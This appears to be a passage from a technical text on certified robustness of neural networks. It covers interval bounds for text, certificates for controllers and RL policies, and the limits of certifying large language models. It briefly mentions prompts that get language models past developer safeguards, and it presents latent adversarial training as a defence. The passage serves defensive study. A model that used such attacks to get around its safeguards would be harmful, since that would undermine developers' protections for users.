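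The vectors of the allowed words are separate points, so Jia and colleagues enclose them in the smallest box that contains them all. Suppose "good" has the vector (0.6, 0.2), "great" has (0.8, 0.3) and "fine" has (0.5, 0.5). The box runs from 0.5 to 0.8 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second. The bound is sound because the box contains every allowed word, but loose because it also contains points such as (0.8, 0.5) that belong to no word. IBP then carries the boxes through the network as it does for images.

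Jia and colleagues add a layer that transforms each word vector before they draw these first boxes, and they train it so that similar words fit into a smaller box. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews in their development set, barely better than guessing between two labels.

The table gives their results for a small convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Data augmentation adds randomly altered reviews to the training data. The genetic attack repeatedly combines and changes word substitutions to find an error.

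| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

IBP training lowered standard accuracy from 89% to 81%. Computing the certificates for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours. Jia and colleagues did not try adversarial training because running the attack at every training step would have been too slow.

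A simpler defence would give all similar words the same vector, so that no substitution could change the output, but chains of similar words would force even some opposites to share a vector. When Jia and colleagues grouped every word with its neighbours, and those with their neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, which included both "good" and "bad".

### Limiting the number of changes

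The box lets every word change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, instead allow at most δ changes, such as three typos in a sentence. They build a tighter shape for this case:

1. Compute the vectors of every sentence that differs from the original by one allowed change.
2. Move each of these points δ times as far from the original sentence.
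3. Take the convex hull of the original and the moved points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them.
4. Pass each corner of this shape through the first layer, record the lowest and highest value of every unit, and continue with IBP.

The hull contains every sentence with exactly δ changes because such a sentence is the average of δ corners. Suppose a sentence has three letters, each with the value 0, and a typo raises a letter's value to 1. The box allows a unit that adds the three values to reach 3. With δ = 2, the hull limits it to 2, the true maximum.

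Text also allows an exact check that is impossible for images, because the number of altered sentences is finite. Huang and colleagues tested every version of each sentence with up to three typos, where a typo replaces a character with one next to it on the keyboard. One sentence had 1,436,026 versions. The table shows the results on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains short extracts from film reviews. HotFlip is the attack they used in adversarial training.

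| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy when every version counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

HotFlip overestimated the adversarially trained network's robustness by 49 percentage points. This is some of the clearest evidence for certified training, because the last column shows the true worst case, independent of any attack or bound. But the advantage of certified training depends on how many versions of a sentence the attack has to search. For synonym substitutions, which allow at most 5,136 versions, adversarial training reached 74.6% in the exhaustive check and IBP training reached 76.5%.

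### Insertions and deletions

Both methods cover only replacements of words or characters. IBP needs a fixed number of coordinates, but deleting the first letter of a sentence shortens the input and moves every later letter by one place. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that ordinary Lipschitz constants don't apply directly either, because they measure changes with ℓp norms.

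*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) instead uses the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Its method, LipsLev, computes a limit $G$ on how much one edit can change the margin $m$, so the prediction is safe against $\lfloor m/G \rfloor$ edits. For example, a margin of 2.5 with $G = 1$ certifies two edits. During training, LipsLev divides the output of each layer by its Lipschitz constant, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below.

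On AG-News, a dataset of news articles, a network with one convolutional layer had 74.80% standard accuracy. LipsLev certified 38.80% of the articles against one edit and 13.93% against two. The network still classified 62.20% of the articles correctly under an attack with one edit and 46.47% with two, so LipsLev may fail to certify many robust predictions. Each certificate took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 29 seconds for checking every single-edit version of an article.

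The restriction also lowers accuracy. On the Stanford sentiment data, the same architecture reached 86% to 89% with ordinary training but only 63% to 67% with LipsLev. Always predicting the more common label would score about 56%.

Some recent results labelled "certified" were measured by attacking the network. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) penalise provable limits on how fast a text classifier's output and its gradient can change. They report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on questions from Yahoo! Answers, but this figure is the accuracy under one search-based attack and counts only texts that the network classified correctly beforehand. Since the network's standard accuracy was 63.3%, it withstood the attack on roughly 57% of all texts.

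### Policies with noisy sensors

In reinforcement learning, a network called the policy chooses actions to earn as much reward as possible. If its sensors are noisy, the perturbation set contains every observation the noise could produce, and the aim is to stop small errors from causing bad actions.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) introduced RADIAL, which trains a policy using bounds on its outputs. Training raises the lower bound on an action's probability if the action turned out better than expected, and reduces the upper bound if it turned out worse. The loss therefore falls only if the policy behaves well for all the observations the bounds cover.

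*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) bounds action values, which are the network's estimates of the future reward from each action. Suppose IBP gives a driving agent these limits:

- Brake: 4.0 to 6.0
- Steer: 3.5 to 4.5
- Accelerate: 1.0 to 3.0

Noise might make the agent steer, because the upper limit for steering exceeds the lower limit for braking, but it cannot make the agent accelerate. The method trains a second estimate of future reward for the case where the agent always takes the worst action that noise could induce. Training then uses this estimate to make the policy more cautious, without running an attack.

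These bounds apply to one decision at a time, but a small mistake can lead to a much worse situation later. The RADIAL study evaluates whole runs by taking the lowest-rated action that noise could cause at each step. This choice is greedy, so the total reward may not be the lowest possible. As with image certificates, the protection also depends on the threat model. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found changes outside the trained set that ordinary policies handled better than RADIAL's did.

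### Training a controller together with its proof

For a drone or a vehicle, engineers often want a guarantee about the whole trajectory, which a Lyapunov function provides. It assigns every state $x$ a number $V(x)$ that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and must fall along every trajectory. For example, if a controller halves the distance $x$ from the target at each step, $V(x) = x^2$ falls to a quarter of its value each time.

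Suppose $V$ falls at every state with $V(x) < c$ except the target. A trajectory that starts in this region can't leave it, because $V$ would have to rise. Under mild conditions, the trajectory also ends at the target, and the region is called a region of attraction. Researchers can train one network as the controller and another as $V$, but *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that training uses only sample states, so a verifier still has to check the conditions everywhere in between.

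In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026), a search finds states that violate the conditions, and the networks train on them. The verifier α,β-CROWN then uses bisection on region size to look for the largest region it can verify. This separation between training and proof resembles SABR and CC-IBP.

Another option is to build part of the proof into the network. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses architectures that make $V$ positive by construction, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check. It also enlarges the certified region without retraining, but leaves systems with more state variables to future work. Size is a general difficulty, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that interval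 bounds are often useless over large regions.

A proof also covers only the equations given to the verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a task with a controller and Lyapunov function for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in two dimensions. To keep the problem simple, the task's designers replaced the drone's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof for this network would extend to the original equations only if the approximation error were bounded.

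### A certificate for a ten-variable drone

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, put the bound directly into the training loss. Their system is a quadrotor model with ten state variables. They want the controlled system to be contracting, which means that any two trajectories $x(t)$ and $x'(t)$ approach each other at a guaranteed rate $c$:

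$$d(x(t), x'(t)) \le e^{-c(t-t_0)}\, d(x(t_0), x'(t_0))$$

One network learns the controller and another learns the distance function $d$, so training can search for a distance under which the trajectories move closer together.

The property holds in a region if a 10-by-10 matrix $G(x)$, calculated from both networks and the drone's equations, meets a condition at every state there. The largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part, $(G + G^\top)/2$, must be zero or less. Training checks this as follows:

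1. CROWN computes a lower and an upper limit for each of the 100 entries of $G$ over the whole region.
2. The program finds the largest eigenvalue that any matrix within these limits could have. Trying every combination of limits would take $2^{100}$ checks, more than $10^{30}$, but a theorem reduces this to $2^{10}$, or 1,024.
3. If the resulting loss is zero or less, the whole region is certified. Otherwise, gradient descent adjusts both networks.

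The way the condition is written affects the tightness of the bounds, because interval methods treat each appearance of a variable as independent. With a single state variable, two equivalent forms are

$$2\Theta^2 J + 2\Theta\dot\Theta + 2c\Theta^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\Theta\big(\dot\Theta + \Theta(J + c)\big)$$

Here Θ describes the learned distance, $\dot\Theta$ is its rate of change and $J$ is the slope of the system's equations. Harapanahalli and colleagues take Θ between 0.5 and 1, $\dot\Theta$ between −2 and −1.5, $J$ between −1 and 1, and $c = 0.5$. Interval arithmetic then gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5 for the first form and −5 to 0 for the second, so only the second proves contraction.

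Training took under ten minutes, excluding compilation, and produced a controller, a distance function and a certified ten-dimensional region. The certificate covers every state in that region, whereas results for image classifiers give the share of test images certified. But the drone may leave the region, and the guarantee holds only while both trajectories, and a shortest path between them, stay inside it. The number of checks also doubles with each extra state variable and would exceed a billion with 30 variables.

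### Obstacles in large language models

Large language models are transformers, which process text through many layers and use attention to combine information from different positions. Certifying them raises several separate problems.

Interval bounds usually get looser with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried IBP on BERT, an early transformer that is small by current standards, and got no usable certificate, which it attributes to intervals growing exponentially with depth. Training can tighten the intervals, but Jia and colleagues' networks still underfit their training data even when made deeper or wider.

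**Attention.** An affine layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies uncertain values by each other. It computes a score for each position, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. IBP bounds each weight separately, without requiring that they add up to 1. Suppose two positions both hold the value 1 and their scores can each be anywhere from −1 to 1. The weighted average is always 1, but IBP allows each weight to range from about 0.12 to 0.88, so it gives an output between about 0.24 and 1.76.

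Small networks can still be certified despite this looseness. Jia and colleagues certified 72.4% of test examples for a classifier with attention that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Lipschitz methods face a different problem, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

**Discrete inputs of variable length.** LipsLev handles insertions and deletions by reading individual characters. Most language models use a tokenizer, which groups characters into tokens before passing them to the network. A typo can split one token into several, so a certificate for character edits needs a bound on how much an edit can change the tokens. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that removing the tokenizer is not an easy solution, because transformers do poorly on some character-level tasks.

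Correct behaviour is harder to specify for a language model than for a classifier, which only has to keep the correct label. A language model can answer a question in many acceptable ways, and whether an answer is harmful may depend on who asks and why. Kohli and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and suggested that systems learn specifications from partial descriptions and human feedback. A developer could train a second network to recognise harmful answers and use its output as the specification, but any proof would then inherit that network's mistakes. Even with an agreed specification, the bound would have to cover a whole generated answer, in which each token affects the next.

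### Certificates for transformers and language models

Deterministic bounds exist for some transformers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite verifiers by Zhouxing Shi and others (2020) and Gregory Bonaert and others (2021) that use zonotopes and interval bounds to prove robustness to synonym substitutions. But in 2025 Abad Rocamora and colleagues still described scaling verification to production models as a challenge, and LipsLev does not cover transformers.

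Randomised smoothing avoids the bounds inside the network, so depth and attention matter less. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to text classification with large language models when an attacker may replace at most $d$ of the $n$ words. The basic argument uses random selections of $s$ words. If a selection contains none of the replaced words, the model receives the same input as before and gives the same answer. The share of votes for any class can therefore change by at most

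$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

With 100 words, selections of 10 and two replacements, Δ is about 0.19. In a two-class task, a class with more than 69% of the votes keeps its majority. With five replacements it needs about 92%, and with seven even a unanimous vote is not enough. *CluCERT* adds a "recovery factor" for predictions that don't change when the meaning stays the same, so its certificates also depend on the value of this factor.

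Like other smoothing certificates, this one is statistical. It covers only classification, so it does not show that a chatbot will refuse every phrasing of a harmful request.

### Attacking the internal activations

Attackers continue to find prompts that make language models produce output their developers tried to prevent. Latent adversarial training tries to prepare a model for such failures without finding the prompts. It splits the network into an earlier part $f_1$ and a later part $f_2$, and searches for a damaging change δ to the activations between them:

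$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} L\big(f_2(f_1(x) + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Different prompts may cause the same kind of failure through similar internal states. If training makes the model behave well in those states, it may also withstand prompts that nobody tested. Activations are continuous, so a search for these states can follow gradients directly instead of trying out words.

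Like ordinary adversarial training, the method approximates the inner maximum by searching with an attack such as PGD, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss over the chosen activations.

Even an exact maximum would not certify the model against prompts, because the set of activations is a guess. The two-unit network from earlier has hidden values of (0.4, 0.1) at the original input. If each value can change by 0.2, the set includes (0.2, 0.3), where the margin is −0.1, although no allowed input produces these values. If each can change by only 0.1, the set leaves out (0.2, 0.1), which the allowed input (0.5, 0.3) produces.

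A certificate based on latent changes would need a region that contains every hidden value the prompts of concern can produce, like the zonotopes in COLT, and then a sound bound on the output of the remaining layers over that region.
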